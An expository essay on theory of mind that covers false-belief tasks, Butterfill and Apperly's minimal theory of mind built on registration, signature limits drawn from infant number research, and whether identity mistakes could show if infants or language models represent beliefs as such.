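# Signature limits and minimal theory of mind as tests of whether language models represent beliefs

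## Tracking what someone believes and representing it as a belief

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what people do by ascribing mental states to them, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The usual test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Participants predict what a person will do or think when something has changed without that person knowing. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. When asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back, adults say the cupboard. Most children start to give this answer at around four, while three-year-olds tend to say the drawer, where the chocolate really is.

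"The cupboard" is the right answer, but people could reach it in different ways. Someone might think of Maxi as falsely believing that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Or they might apply a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for objects where they last set eyes on them", which the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill discuss in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (2009). Or they might keep a record of who last encountered which object where, a relation Butterfill and Apperly call registration, and expect people to act as if the object were still there. All three methods give the same answer, so more stories about moved objects would not show which one a person was using.

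Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, use an analogy to explain the difference between tracking and representing. Suppose Sinéad has no conception of a toxin but treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. She doesn't eat it, offer it to her family or bother to hide it from rivals. These habits help her because foul-smelling food is often toxic. She therefore tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odour. Their question about minds is, roughly, "whether belief has something like an odour".

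Tracking a belief here means responding in ways that fit what someone believes, regardless of what one represents in order to do so. Representing a belief as such means representing someone as being in a state whose content may be false and presents things in a particular way. A thief who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view exploits a fact about what other people can see, but she may have no concept of seeing. Butterfill and Apperly would say she has a theory of mind ability, but would leave open whether she has theory of mind cognition, their term for representing mental states as such.

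Many developmental psychologists have taken success on false-belief tasks as the mark of a real grasp of belief, and the psychologist Hannes Rakoczy describes the tasks as the "litmus test" for it. But on Rakoczy's account, a real grasp of belief includes knowing not only that people can be wrong, but also that their representations are subjective and aspectual. In Maxi's story, he is wrong about where the chocolate is, but nothing depends on how he thinks of the chocolate itself.

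### Belief reports and substitution

Ana is furious with whoever keeps parking a grey van across her drive. She is fond of her dentist and doesn't know that the dentist owns the van. Ana believes that the owner of the van is inconsiderate. Philosophers call a state like this a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude (such as belief, hope or fear) towards a proposition, which is what the words after "that" express. Beliefs also have a characteristic role in a person's psychology. Perceptions cause and justify them, and they interact with other beliefs and with desires to produce action.

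Ana's belief is also aspectual. She thinks badly of the man as the owner of the van and well of him as her dentist, so she will leave an angry note on his windscreen in the morning and thank him for the filling in the afternoon. Someone who knew only which man her beliefs were about could not predict or explain both actions.

Philosophers usually illustrate the point with Superman. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is her colleague Clark Kent, but it seems wrong to conclude that she believes that Clark Kent can fly. Yet the inference uses an ordinary rule of logic: if *a* is *b*, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*, so one name may replace the other. The rule works well elsewhere. For example, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too.

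Lois doesn't know who Clark is, which explains why she wouldn't draw the conclusion herself. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out that her ignorance doesn't explain how the rest of us, who do know, can apply the rule to two truths and reach an apparent falsehood.

Another argument, laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, starts from Lois's rationality. Lois sincerely accepts "Superman is strong" and sincerely denies "Clark Kent is strong". If people believe what they sincerely accept, and if the names are interchangeable in reports of belief, then she believes a proposition and its negation, which would make her irrational. But she is rational, and only lacks a piece of information that she couldn't get by reflection. The logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that a report of belief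 concerns how a person represents a thing as well as the thing itself. On his view, the two names stand for different ways of thinking when they come after "Lois believes that", so swapping them changes what the report is about.

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames reject this. They hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, and that the report sounds false only because it is misleading. In the same way, "John is sober today" is true of a man who never drinks but suggests something false. On Salmon's account, someone believes a proposition if they believe it under at least one way of grasping it, and Lois believes this one under the way associated with "Superman". The resistance to substituting "Clark Kent" for "Superman" is then pragmatic, meaning that it comes from what speakers convey by a sentence beyond what makes it true. Critics answer that ordinary speakers show no sign of meaning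 more than they say when they report Lois's beliefs.

For the purposes of prediction I don't think much hangs on who is right, and the reason is easiest to see with Superman's enemy.

Lex Luthor believes that he should hide if Superman is nearby, but when he sees Clark Kent across the street, he keeps walking. Predicting this requires tracking how Lex thinks of the man, whether that is part of the meaning of "believes" or, as Salmon holds, part of the manner in which Lex believes. Simple relations between people and things don't require this. Someone standing to the left of Clark Kent is also standing to the left of Superman, and someone who last met Clark Kent in the lift last met Superman there, whether or not anyone knows they are the same man.

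### Signature limits

Sinéad's mistakes would show that she picks her food by smell. She would eat an odourless poison and refuse a harmless ripe cheese, while someone who understood toxicity would have no particular reason to do either. A signature limit is a pattern of failure like this, which results from the model or mechanism in use and so can identify it. Apperly and Butterfill took the idea from research on number.

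In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) let infants of 10 and 12 months watch an experimenter put crackers, one at a time, into two opaque containers. Each infant then crawled to one of them. With one cracker against two, 13 of 16 infants at each age chose the larger number, and the result was the same with two against three. Only 8 of 16 did so with two against four, and only 6 of 16 with three against six. If infants compared quantities by their ratio, two against four should have been as easy as one against two. The pattern makes sense if they open a separate mental file for each object and can keep no more than about three files per container. When the crackers lay in full view on trays, 13 of 16 infants chose six over three, so a lack of interest in larger amounts doesn't explain the failures.

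With large collections, infants' ability to tell two numbers apart is limited by the ratio between them, not by a ceiling of three. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, showed infants displays of 8 or 16 dots until they grew bored, and then alternated the old number with the new one. The infants looked longer at the new number, 6.2 seconds on average against 4.7, even though Xu and Spelke had controlled for the size, density and brightness of the dots. With 8 and 12 dots, the study found no difference in looking time.

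| Comparison | Ratio | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 hidden crackers | 1:2 | 10 and 12 months | success |
| 2 v 3 hidden crackers | 2:3 | 10 and 12 months | success |
| 2 v 4 hidden crackers | 1:2 | 12 months | failure |
| 8 v 16 dots | 1:2 | 6 months | success |
| 8 v 12 dots | 2:3 | 6 months | failure |

A single scale of difficulty does not easily explain this pattern. The two experiments used different methods, since one required infants to remember hidden food and the other only required them to look. But Xu and Spelke cite an earlier study in which infants distinguished two dots from three but not four from six under very similar conditions. In *Core systems of number*, Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke (2004) reviewed evidence of the same signatures in adults and other animals, and argued for two systems, one for representing small sets exactly and one for representing large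 quantities approximately.

Another result from Feigenson and colleagues is closer to Sinéad's case. When infants could choose between one huge cracker and two small ones with half its total area, 12 of 16 took the huge one, which was just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the total areas were equal, the infants chose at chance. So infants who had seemed to choose the greater number of crackers in earlier trials were probably choosing the greater total amount, because in those trials the option with more crackers always had more cracker in total.

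A pattern of failure is weaker evidence for one explanation when other explanations also predict it. In *A unified account of numerosity perception*, Cheyette and Piantadosi derived mathematically that a single system with a limited capacity for information, used optimally, would be near-perfect up to about four items and increasingly inaccurate beyond that. If they are right, the break between small and large numbers is real but is weaker evidence for two systems than it looked. Apperly and Butterfill accept that researchers disagree about how the number systems divide. Their analogy requires a limit that neither the subject matter nor a general shortage of language, memory or attention explains. For belief, the obvious place to look for such a limit is a story in which someone doesn't know that two things are one, because a record of who met which object where can't distinguish Superman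 from Clark Kent.

### Two questions about language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve its predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Such models now pass many false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review results in which GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did about as well as six-year-olds on newly written stories. But a good score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Human writing contains many examples of people looking for things where they left them, and a network could learn from it to represent beliefs, to keep a simpler record, to apply a rule about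 behaviour, or to pick up on wording that tends to go with one answer.

The wording of a story affects how models answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available models on stories that ended either with "John thinks the book is in the..." or with "John looks for the book in the...". "Thinks" pushed the models towards the answer that fits a false belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found the same bias even in stories where the character had watched the object move and so had no false belief. A model with this bias will get some false-belief stories right just because they contain "thinks". But Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" pushes human readers the same way, by an amount within the range they saw in models,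 so the bias alone can't show that a reader doesn't represent beliefs.

Whether a model represents Maxi as believing something when it predicts where he will look is a separate question from whether the model itself believes anything, for instance that the chocolate is in the drawer. People seldom confuse these questions when thinking about animals. A dog that trots to its bowl at six may well believe there is food in it, and have no notion that anybody believes anything. The questions are easier to confuse with language models because they produce sentences. A person who says "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard" is normally expressing a belief about a belief, but a model can write that sentence whether or not it believes anything or represents Maxi as believing something.

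## The two-systems view: belief tracking without the concept of belief

The idea that someone could track beliefs without representing them as such came from two puzzles about people. The first is that infants seem to pass false-belief tasks that three-year-olds fail. In 2005 the psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported an experiment in which 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon go into a green box. The slice then moved to a yellow box while the actor couldn't see. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the slice was, than when she reached into the green one. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so they seem to have expected her to act on her false belief. When she had seen the slice move, the pattern reversed.

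Three-year-olds can show both patterns at once. In studies that Apperly and Butterfill review, experimenters asked children where Sam would look for some cheese that somebody had moved while he slept. The children said he would look where the cheese now was. But when an experimenter wondered aloud where Sam was going to look, they looked at the place where he thought it was. In one study, children who looked at the correct place were still confident enough in their wrong spoken answer to bet counters on it.

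The other puzzle is that evidence conflicts on whether adults track beliefs automatically. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, call a process automatic if it happens whether or not it is relevant to what the person is trying to do. Some results suggest that belief tracking is not automatic in this sense. Adults with no particular reason to attend to a character's beliefs were slower to answer a surprise question about her false belief than a matched control question, as if they had to work out the belief when asked. Other results suggest that it is automatic. In one task, adults had to move a computer mouse to a ball while a bystander on the screen had a false belief about where the ball was. Nobody had asked them to think about the bystander, but the path of the mouse bent towards the place where the bystander thought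 the ball was.

Apperly and Butterfill think both puzzles have to do with how much work it takes to reason about beliefs. Suppose a woman reaches for the salt because she sees white grains, takes them for sugar and wants to sweeten her pie. To explain her action this way, an observer has to combine a perception, a belief and an intention, and see that they make the action reasonable. The observer also can't say in advance what might be relevant. For example, the woman may know it is salt and be playing a trick on her guests. Reasoning like this should take a lot of working memory and attention. Infants have little of either, and adults in the middle of a conversation or a fight need what they have for other things.

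One response is that infants are born with a mental module for beliefs. Apperly and Butterfill don't argue against this, but they object that innateness would explain only how infants have the concept so early, not how anyone could apply it with little effort. Practice doesn't fully explain this either. It can make hard tasks automatic, as when an adult sees "4+6" and thinks of ten without meaning to, but infants haven't had the practice, and it doesn't explain quick responses to new situations.

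On the two-systems view, people have a flexible system and an efficient one for tracking beliefs. The flexible system develops over several years, along with language and self-control, and can ascribe any belief that the person using it could hold. The efficient system is present in infancy and remains in adults, and some other animals may have something like it. It takes little mental effort because it uses a simpler model of minds. If the efficient system guides where a three-year-old looks and the flexible one guides what she says, it is less surprising that her gaze and her answers disagree.

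### Four principles

Butterfill and Apperly show how simple such a model could be by building one. They start with an imaginary observer, Lucky, who can represent people's bodily movements but not what the movements are for, and give her four principles. None of the principles is strictly true of people, but they only have to give Lucky the right predictions often enough to be useful.

The first principle is that bodily movements form units directed to goals. Goals are defined by function rather than intention, because intentions are among the states that are too demanding for Lucky to represent. A goal is an outcome that the movements have the function of bringing about. On the simplest account of function, movements of that type have brought about the outcome in the past, and these movements are happening partly for that reason. Identifying goals in this sense is enough for some imitation.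 If Lucky sees someone twist and pull at a lid, she can identify opening the jar as the goal and do whatever it takes to open one herself.

The second principle is that agents can't act on an object unless they have encountered it. An agent encounters an object when it is in her field, which is the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and so on, with no opaque barrier in between. The field roughly matches what the agent can perceive, but it is defined using only physical facts. Butterfill and Apperly apply the principle to a 2001 experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food while a barrier blocked a dominant rival's view. Low-ranking chimpanzees went for the food more often in this condition than when the rival had watched too. A chimpanzee who had the second principle would expect the rival to leave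 the food alone, since the rival had never encountered it.

In another condition, the rival saw where the food went, but a barrier then blocked its view while the food was moved. Low-ranking chimpanzees again went for the food more often than when the rival had seen everything. The second principle can't explain this because the rival has encountered the food, just not in its new place. To capture this, Butterfill and Apperly introduce registration, a relation between an agent, an object and a place. An agent registers an object at a place if and only if that is where the agent most recently encountered it. The registration is correct if the object is really there. The third principle is that an agent must correctly register an object to succeed in an action directed at it. A chimpanzee who understood this would expect its rival to fail to get the moved food.

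Lucky can also use the third principle in reverse. If she sees someone walk straight to a hidden object and pick it up, she can infer that this person registers it correctly, even if she never saw them encounter it. This seems to conflict with the rule about most recent encounters, an objection the philosopher John Michael raised in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* (2013). Butterfill answered that all the principles together define registration, and that later ones override earlier ones when they conflict. Encountering is therefore the usual source of a registration but not the only one. Butterfill thinks registration could not otherwise explain everything infants do. For example, in one of the studies Michael had in mind, somebody tells the agent that the object has moved. None of the four principles covers being told things, so a model of that study needs another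 rule.

According to the fourth principle, registration is a cause of action. When agents act towards a particular object, they act as if it were where they register it. Lucky can now pass the task with the melon. The actor most recently encountered the melon in the green box, so she registers it there and will reach into that box if she is trying to get the melon. If she watched it move, she most recently encountered it in the yellow box, so she will reach there instead. With only two boxes, Lucky could use the third principle to rule out the yellow box when the actor hasn't seen the move, since an actor who can't succeed shouldn't reach into the box with the melon in it. But Lucky couldn't use that principle to predict that the actor will try the green box, rather than a third box or none at all.

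All of this assumes that Lucky knows the actor's goal. John Michael and Wayne Christensen objected that working out someone's goal can depend on tracking their beliefs, and that Butterfill and Apperly had said little about goals. Butterfill and Apperly replied in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (2016) by adding a simple relation of preference, which links an agent and a pair of outcomes to a probability. The probability rises each time the agent could pursue either outcome and pursues the first. Once it is high enough, an observer stops expecting the agent to pursue the second. For example, if a caterpillar has kept choosing cheese over an apple and someone swaps them behind its back, the preference gives its goal and the registration gives the place where it will look for the cheese, and neither requires a proposition.

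### Why identity mistakes fall outside the model

Butterfill and Apperly derive the model's main limit from a pair of inferences. The inferences use names from *The Long Kiss Goodnight*, a 1996 film in which a teacher called Samantha turns out to be an assassin called Charly.

1. Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore.
2. Charly is Samantha.
3. Therefore, Mitch believes that Samantha is in Baltimore.

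Like the inference about Lois Lane and Clark Kent, this one is invalid on nearly all views of belief, since Mitch may not know that the two are one. Now put registration in place of belief:

1. Mitch registers ⟨Charly, Baltimore⟩.
2. Charly is Samantha.
3. Therefore, Mitch registers ⟨Samantha, Baltimore⟩.

This one is valid because registration relates Mitch to a woman and a city, and the names inside the brackets only identify them. Charly and Samantha are the same woman, so ⟨Charly, Baltimore⟩ and ⟨Samantha, Baltimore⟩ are the same pair written in two ways. More formally, let R(*m*, *c*, *b*) mean that Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore. If *c* = *s*, then R(*m*, *c*, *b*) holds exactly when R(*m*, *s*, *b*) does. Mitch encountered her if she was in his field, so the rule for registration doesn't depend on what he calls her or who he thinks she is.

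Suppose Mitch doesn't know that Charly and Samantha are the same person. He saw Charly in Baltimore this morning and is now looking for Samantha. By the fourth principle, he should act as if Samantha were in Baltimore, so Lucky expects him to go back there. When he searches other cities instead, Lucky can't explain why. In cases like this, the model gives her a definite but wrong prediction.

The opposite mistake is to take two individuals for one, as the debt collectors do in *The Big Lebowski* when they confuse two men with the same name. Lucky has separate registrations for the two men, so an encounter with one doesn't change her record of the other. But people who think there is only one man will take whatever they learn about either to be about the same person, and Lucky will miss the conclusions they carry over from one to the other.

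Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to cover properties other than place, such as colour or kind. This helps with many mistakes, though it may not fix this one. For example, a man who sees a sponge painted to look like a rock, but only from across the room, might register it as a rock. Lucky could then predict that he won't try to wash up with it. Substitution does no harm here, because "he registers the sponge as a rock" sounds odd but correctly describes one object and one property it lacks. This is a type mistake, and a record of objects and properties can handle it.

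The same method doesn't work for Mitch. To capture his mistake, Lucky would have to record that Mitch registers Charly as having the property of not being Samantha. But Charly is Samantha, so this is the same as recording that he registers Samantha as not being Samantha, which doesn't let Lucky predict where he will look for her. Mitch's belief could be true only if Charly and Samantha were two women, but there is only one woman for him to register. This is why only success with an identity mistake, not a type mistake, rules out a minimal theory of mind.

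The difference matters for a study in which Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon aimed to show that 18-month-olds can ascribe beliefs about which particular object someone is facing. The study used two toy penguins, one solid and one that could be taken apart to hide a key. The two looked the same when the divisible one was assembled. The infants learned that one penguin of each type was always present and that an agent would expect to find the divisible one in pieces. In the test, the divisible penguin stood assembled in view, and the solid one was under a cover. The infants seemed to expect the agent to mistake the penguin in view for the solid one and conclude that the divisible one was under the cover. Butterfill and Apperly point out that this reasoning is about types. The agent only has to think that this is a solid penguin, that there is always a divisible one, and that it must therefore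 be under the cover.

One difficulty for their reading is that "there is always a divisible one" isn't about any particular penguin, and they hold that registration can't track beliefs like that either. For example, a belief that there is no red ball in the cupboard involves a quantifier (an expression such as "no", "some" or "every"), and there is no ball for the believer to be related to. Also, no one can register a thing that never existed. A variation they suggest for scrub-jays, birds that hide food and protect it from thieves, could avoid the difficulty. A jay probably doesn't care which worms its rival knows about, so it might track a relation between rivals, places and types of food. The infants could similarly track a relation to types of penguin. A model could get some beliefs about absence right in a similar way, by treating "empty" as a property of the cupboard. Mistakes about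 identity are a better test because they are harder to accommodate with such changes.

Lages and Scheel (2016), in *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking*, infer that a system based on registrations also couldn't track beliefs about mental states, such as a friend's belief that you like peppermint chocolates. They base this on a passage where Apperly and Butterfill say that registrations must affect action independently of other psychological states. But in their manuscript, Apperly and Butterfill also allow such states to interact, as long as a fixed rule can describe how. A more direct argument is that registration relates an agent to an object and a place or property, so unlike belief, it can't have another mental state nested inside it.

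### What people see and how it looks to them

Two people sit facing each other across a table, and a card between them shows a number that looks like a 6 to one person and a 9 to the other. Psychologists say the person who sees a 6 uses Level 1 perspective-taking to work out that the other can see the card, and Level 2 to work out that it looks like a 9 to her.

Encountering is enough for Level 1. The card is in her field until someone puts a screen in front of her. But when one person sees a 6 and the other sees a 9, both encounter the same card with the same ink on it. Encountering is defined without reference to appearances or the possibility of illusion, so someone who tracks only encountering can't represent the difference between what the two people see. Low and colleagues treat this as the same limit as the one on identity, since both concern how someone represents a thing.

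The argument seems a little weaker here, though. Apperly and Butterfill allow registrations to include the agent's position, and an observer could in principle use that position to calculate which way up the numeral looks to the agent. The four principles don't include this calculation, but adding it doesn't seem logically impossible, unlike in Mitch's case.

### Two experiments with puppets and balls

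Butterfill and Apperly designed two experiments that would test for identity mistakes in infants too young to answer questions. The first uses a puppet with a hollowed-out face and body. The puppet looks like one person, Charly, from one angle and like another, Samantha, from another, and a viewer has to look from straight ahead to see both. An infant and a woman sit across a table from each other, and a screen hides each one's side from the other.

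The puppet starts on the infant's side of the screen. It comes out, and the woman sees it as Charly. It then goes back behind the screen and turns around, so that the infant, but not the woman, discovers that it has two appearances. When it comes out again, the woman sees it as Samantha, and the puppet leaves the stage. The woman now has reason to think Charly is still behind the screen, and she reaches around it.

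Infants who can ascribe the mistake to her should find this reach less surprising than in a control version where she plainly knows there is only one puppet. Infants who rely on registrations have no reason to treat the versions differently, because in both the woman last encountered the puppet as it left and so has no reason to look for it behind the screen.

The second experiment uses two balls that look exactly alike. The infant can see both together, but because of the screen and the timing, the woman only ever sees one at a time and has reason to think there is only one. When a ball comes out from behind the screen and leaves, she should conclude that nothing is left behind it, although the other ball is still there. Infants who ascribe this belief to her should look longer if she reaches round the screen than in a version where she knows about both balls. If the woman had earlier seen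 the first ball go behind the screen, infants who track only registrations would still take her to register that ball there, and her reach would make sense to them.

### Registrations and rules about behaviour

Failing these tests wouldn't show that an infant uses registrations. The infant might instead follow the rule that people look for objects where they last saw them. This rule also relates people to objects, so someone who followed it would, like Lucky, predict that Mitch will go back to Baltimore. Identity mistakes can distinguish representing beliefs from using either registrations or the rule, but they can't show which of those two an infant uses.

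Butterfill and Apperly accept that no amount of successful prediction could, in principle, show that someone has a theory of mind. An observer with unlimited memory who knew everyone's entire history of behaviour and every regularity in it could predict what people do without one. Butterfill and Apperly suggest asking for explanations instead. If someone says that Maxi went to the cupboard because he thinks his chocolate is there, they would credit the speaker with at least a minimal theory of mind.

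Infants and animals can't answer such questions, so researchers look for less direct signs. One is altercentric interference, where someone else's perspective interferes with judgments about one's own. In a study by Dana Samson, Apperly and others, adults saw a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure who could see all or only some of them. They took longer to say how many discs they could see when the figure saw fewer. This happened even when they judged only their own view for 52 trials in a row. A rule that predicts what someone will do next from the direction of their head doesn't include a count of what they see, so it would produce nothing to interfere with the participant's own count.

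In the 2013 symposium, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested a simpler explanation: the figure's gaze draws attention to one part of the room. Apperly replied that when the figure and the participant saw the same number of discs, participants answered faster about the figure's view than about their own, though the pictures were identical. And when experimenters replaced the figure with a stick that was yellow on one side, and sometimes asked how many discs were on the yellow side, the interference disappeared. These are reasonable answers for adults. Since nobody doubted that adults represent what others see, the answers matter because they support using interference as a test in other cases.

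Scrub-jays provide another kind of evidence. In an experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, jays hid some food while another bird watched and some in private. Later, when they were alone, jays that had stolen food in the past moved what the other bird had seen them hide and left the rest. Jays that had never stolen moved little of either. A rule about how onlookers behave doesn't easily explain why a bird's own thefts should matter. But a jay that represents actions as directed at goals could learn from its own stealing what other birds might do.

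The philosopher Shannon Spaulding raised a more basic worry in the symposium. She argued that a minimal theory of mind requires no concept of a mental state, so those who explain infants' behaviour by rules could accept all of it without contradicting themselves. Butterfill replied that it matters little which models count as theories of *mind*, because a model built from associations between behaviours and a model built from registrations are different conjectures either way.

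He also withdrew the published claim that registrations are not representations. His reason was that registrations can be correct or incorrect, and on some views that is all a representation needs. The limit on identity holds whether or not we call registrations representations, because it depends on their being about objects themselves, with no particular way of thinking of them.

### What could work and what people do

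The construction of Lucky shows what could be enough to pass false-belief tasks. If the argument is sound, passing the melon task doesn't require representing beliefs as such, even if every infant does represent them. Butterfill and Apperly don't claim to have shown what infants, chimpanzees or jays represent. They also doubt that anyone who uses the four principles represents them explicitly.

The claim that the efficient system in humans uses a minimal theory of mind is a further conjecture, and evidence could count against it. Butterfill and Apperly's 2016 reply again compares this system with infants' sense of small numbers. As infants learn to crawl and search through boxes, they use their number sense in new ways, but its limit stays at about three items. If the efficient system for beliefs is similar, its limit on identity should stay the same while the behaviour that depends on it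 grows more sophisticated. The limit should even appear in the quick responses of adults who answer correctly when they have time to think. If errors about identity instead faded as children gained memory and general knowledge, that would suggest that limited memory and knowledge had caused them. The conjecture also requires that one person's two systems can produce incompatible predictions about the same scene.

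A single failure could have other causes, and Butterfill discussed two of them in the symposium. A task may demand too much memory or include a confusing question, in which case researchers should compare it with a task that is as similar as possible but doesn't involve belief. The participants may also not understand the subject matter. Infants who had no grasp of identity would fail to track other people's mistakes about it, whatever model of minds they used. Butterfill cited evidence that 14-month-olds understand enough about the identity of objects. The one-system view puts much more weight on task demands.

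Michael also worried that the limits were arbitrary. Researchers who study number can explain an infant's errors using independent knowledge of the format in which the mind stores quantities, but nobody knows how infants store what other people have encountered. Butterfill answered that the limits follow from the theory's content, much as a mistaken theory of physics leads to the same wrong predictions whoever holds it and however they store it.

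If so, the limits should hold for anything that uses the model, including a machine. Another participant asked how to tell whether a robot had a minimal or a full theory of mind. Apperly thought that full reasoning about beliefs would face what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of limiting a search to what is relevant when almost anything might be. He therefore expected a workable system to need simplifying assumptions, which would lead to signature limits.

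## The one-system view: the same errors explained by task demands

The argument for a minimal model of minds starts from the premise that reasoning about beliefs as such is mentally demanding. Some philosophers and psychologists think infants can do it anyway. On the one-system view, a single capacity to represent beliefs as such appears early in life. People with this capacity still fail tests of it because the tests also require them to remember a series of events, hold back a tempting answer and work out what the experimenter is asking. For example, an infant who looks at the wrong box may understand belief but have lost track of the puppets.

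### Why three-year-olds say the drawer

Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues think that a three-year-old, like an infant, works out that Maxi believes his chocolate is in the cupboard. But to answer a spoken question, the child must also select a response and inhibit the one that comes most readily, which is the place where she knows the chocolate is. She can't yet do all three at once, perhaps because the connections between the brain regions involved are immature. An infant who watches someone reach into a box only has to work out what that person believes.

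Evan Westra, in *Talking about Minds*, compares this with two similar accounts. The psychologist Alan Leslie and his colleagues hold that people assume by default that others share their beliefs, and need a further process to override this assumption. The philosopher Peter Carruthers points out that the child has to work out what Maxi thinks, and also what the experimenter wants to know and what reply would tell him.

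Some children pass false-belief tasks before age four when experimenters make the tasks less demanding, and children who are good at suppressing a dominant response tend to pass earlier. In a meta-analysis Westra cites, however, false-belief performance and executive functioning (roughly, the control of attention, memory and impulses) shared only about 8% of their variance after the analysts adjusted for age and verbal ability.

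The results of a study of deaf signers in Nicaragua are harder to explain by self-control. The first version of their sign language, which children in Managua began to develop in the late 1970s, had no words for mental states. Adults who used this version failed a non-verbal false-belief task that required a response. Several years later, after mixing with younger signers who had such words, they did significantly better, though their self-control had presumably matured long before.

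Butterfill and Apperly take the influence of language, siblings and training as evidence that infants don't yet represent beliefs. Westra thinks experience instead teaches children when beliefs are relevant to a conversation. People say that Sally opened the jar "because she wanted a cookie", without adding that she believed there were cookies in it. A child used to this may take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean "Where must Sally look in order to find it?" Three-year-olds tended to pass when experimenters asked where Sally would look *first*. The Nicaraguan result fits this explanation less well, since the task didn't depend on a verbal question. The two-systems view also predicts that language helps the flexible system.

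All these accounts assume that infants pass false-belief tasks by representing beliefs. In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) consider this an open question and call for a large collaborative study to settle it.

Even if infants do represent beliefs, the demands of answering a question can't explain a failure specific to beliefs about identity. Suppose a child's gaze correctly anticipates where Maxi will go, but not what someone will do after mistaking one puppet for two. Neither task requires a spoken answer, so a one-system theorist has to find some other difference between them.

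### One set of concepts, used with more or less effort

Carruthers argues in *Mindreading in adults* (2017) that people have a single set of concepts for thinking about minds. In his view, the mindreading system applies these concepts automatically where it can, but often requires memory, attention and other executive resources. He allows that this could also count as a two-systems account. His disagreement with Apperly and Butterfill is therefore mainly about whether quick judgments use simpler concepts than slow ones, and less about the number of systems.

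Carruthers explains the evidence about adults by the demands of the tasks. Adults are slow to answer a surprise question about a character's belief because they have to retrieve the belief from long-term memory. The delay disappears when the question comes soon after the event that produced the belief. Similarly, working out that a 6 looks like a 9 from across the table may be hard because it requires mentally rotating the numeral, which takes effort even when nobody else is there.

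Carruthers also thinks the system gains concepts and connections as children grow up, but on his view it doesn't begin with a ban on certain contents. Suppose an infant sees that all the balls in a box are red, and then sees someone look into the box. Carruthers asks why the infant shouldn't judge that this person registers that all the balls are red. Butterfill and Apperly can answer that this isn't registration as they define it, because it relates the person to a fact rather than to an object and its properties. An infant who made the judgment would have a richer model than Lucky's, and the experiments are meant to test whether infants have one.

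Both sides appeal to infants' own understanding of identity. Butterfill needs it for infants' failures to be informative, while Carruthers treats it as a reason to expect infants to succeed.

Westra also argues against the idea that speed requires a simple, closed-off system. He thinks much mindreading is spontaneous but not automatic, meaning that it happens quickly and without instruction but depends on what people know and want. In an experiment by Fruzsina Elekes and colleagues, adults judged numerals on a screen that lay flat between them and a partner. The partner's presence slowed them down only if they thought the partner was doing the same task and the numeral, such as a 6, would look different from the other side. If Level 2 perspective-taking always required slow, deliberate reasoning, people would have no reason to do it here, since it only slowed them down.

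Westra suggests that participants had learned a rule such as "if I see 6, he sees 9" and could recall it without mentally rotating anything. That would explain their speed, but it also lets defenders of the two-systems view reply that someone could use a learned pairing of numerals and positions without representing how anything looks to anyone, so the result doesn't show that quick mindreading uses the concept of an appearance.

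A second line of evidence concerns Level 1. People's attention tends to follow the direction someone else is facing. When the face wore goggles, attention followed it only among participants who had handled a similar pair and found they could see through them. Two-systems theorists can reply that background knowledge affects whose view people attend to, while a closed-off process then calculates what that person sees. Westra answers that such a process would be only one part of the perspective-taking system, which as a whole would still be open to background knowledge.

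### Counting the steps in an identity task

In *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob finds the missing difference between location and identity tasks by going through an experiment by Jason Low and Joseph Watts. Participants first learn that a man prefers blue things to red ones. They then watch a puppet that is red on one side and blue on the other. The man watches from the opposite side, so he always sees the other colour. The puppet goes into one box, showing red to the participants and blue to the man. The participants, but not the man, then discover that it has two colours. The puppet comes out, now showing red to the man, and goes into a second box. The man should conclude that there are two puppets and look for the blue one in the first box.

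| What participants must do | Moved-object task | Two-coloured puppet |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the object | It moves from the first box to the second | The same |
| Revise their own view of the object | Only its place | Its place and its colours |
| Revise what they took the agent to have seen | No | Yes: he saw blue go into the first box, not red |
| Revise what they took him to want | No | Yes: the puppet in the first box is one he would like |
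| Ascribe false beliefs | One: it is in the first box | Three: there are two puppets, the blue one is in the first box, the red one is in the second |
| Expect him to look in | The first box | The first box |

In the moved-object task, participants can leave the agent's belief as it was when he stopped watching. With the puppet, they have to revise it and then use the revised belief to interpret what he sees next. Jacob thinks this revision, rather than any difficulty with beliefs about identity, could explain why few adults looked at the right box in time. The experimenters measured gaze only 1,750 milliseconds after the last event, but set no time limit for the spoken answer, which most adults got right.

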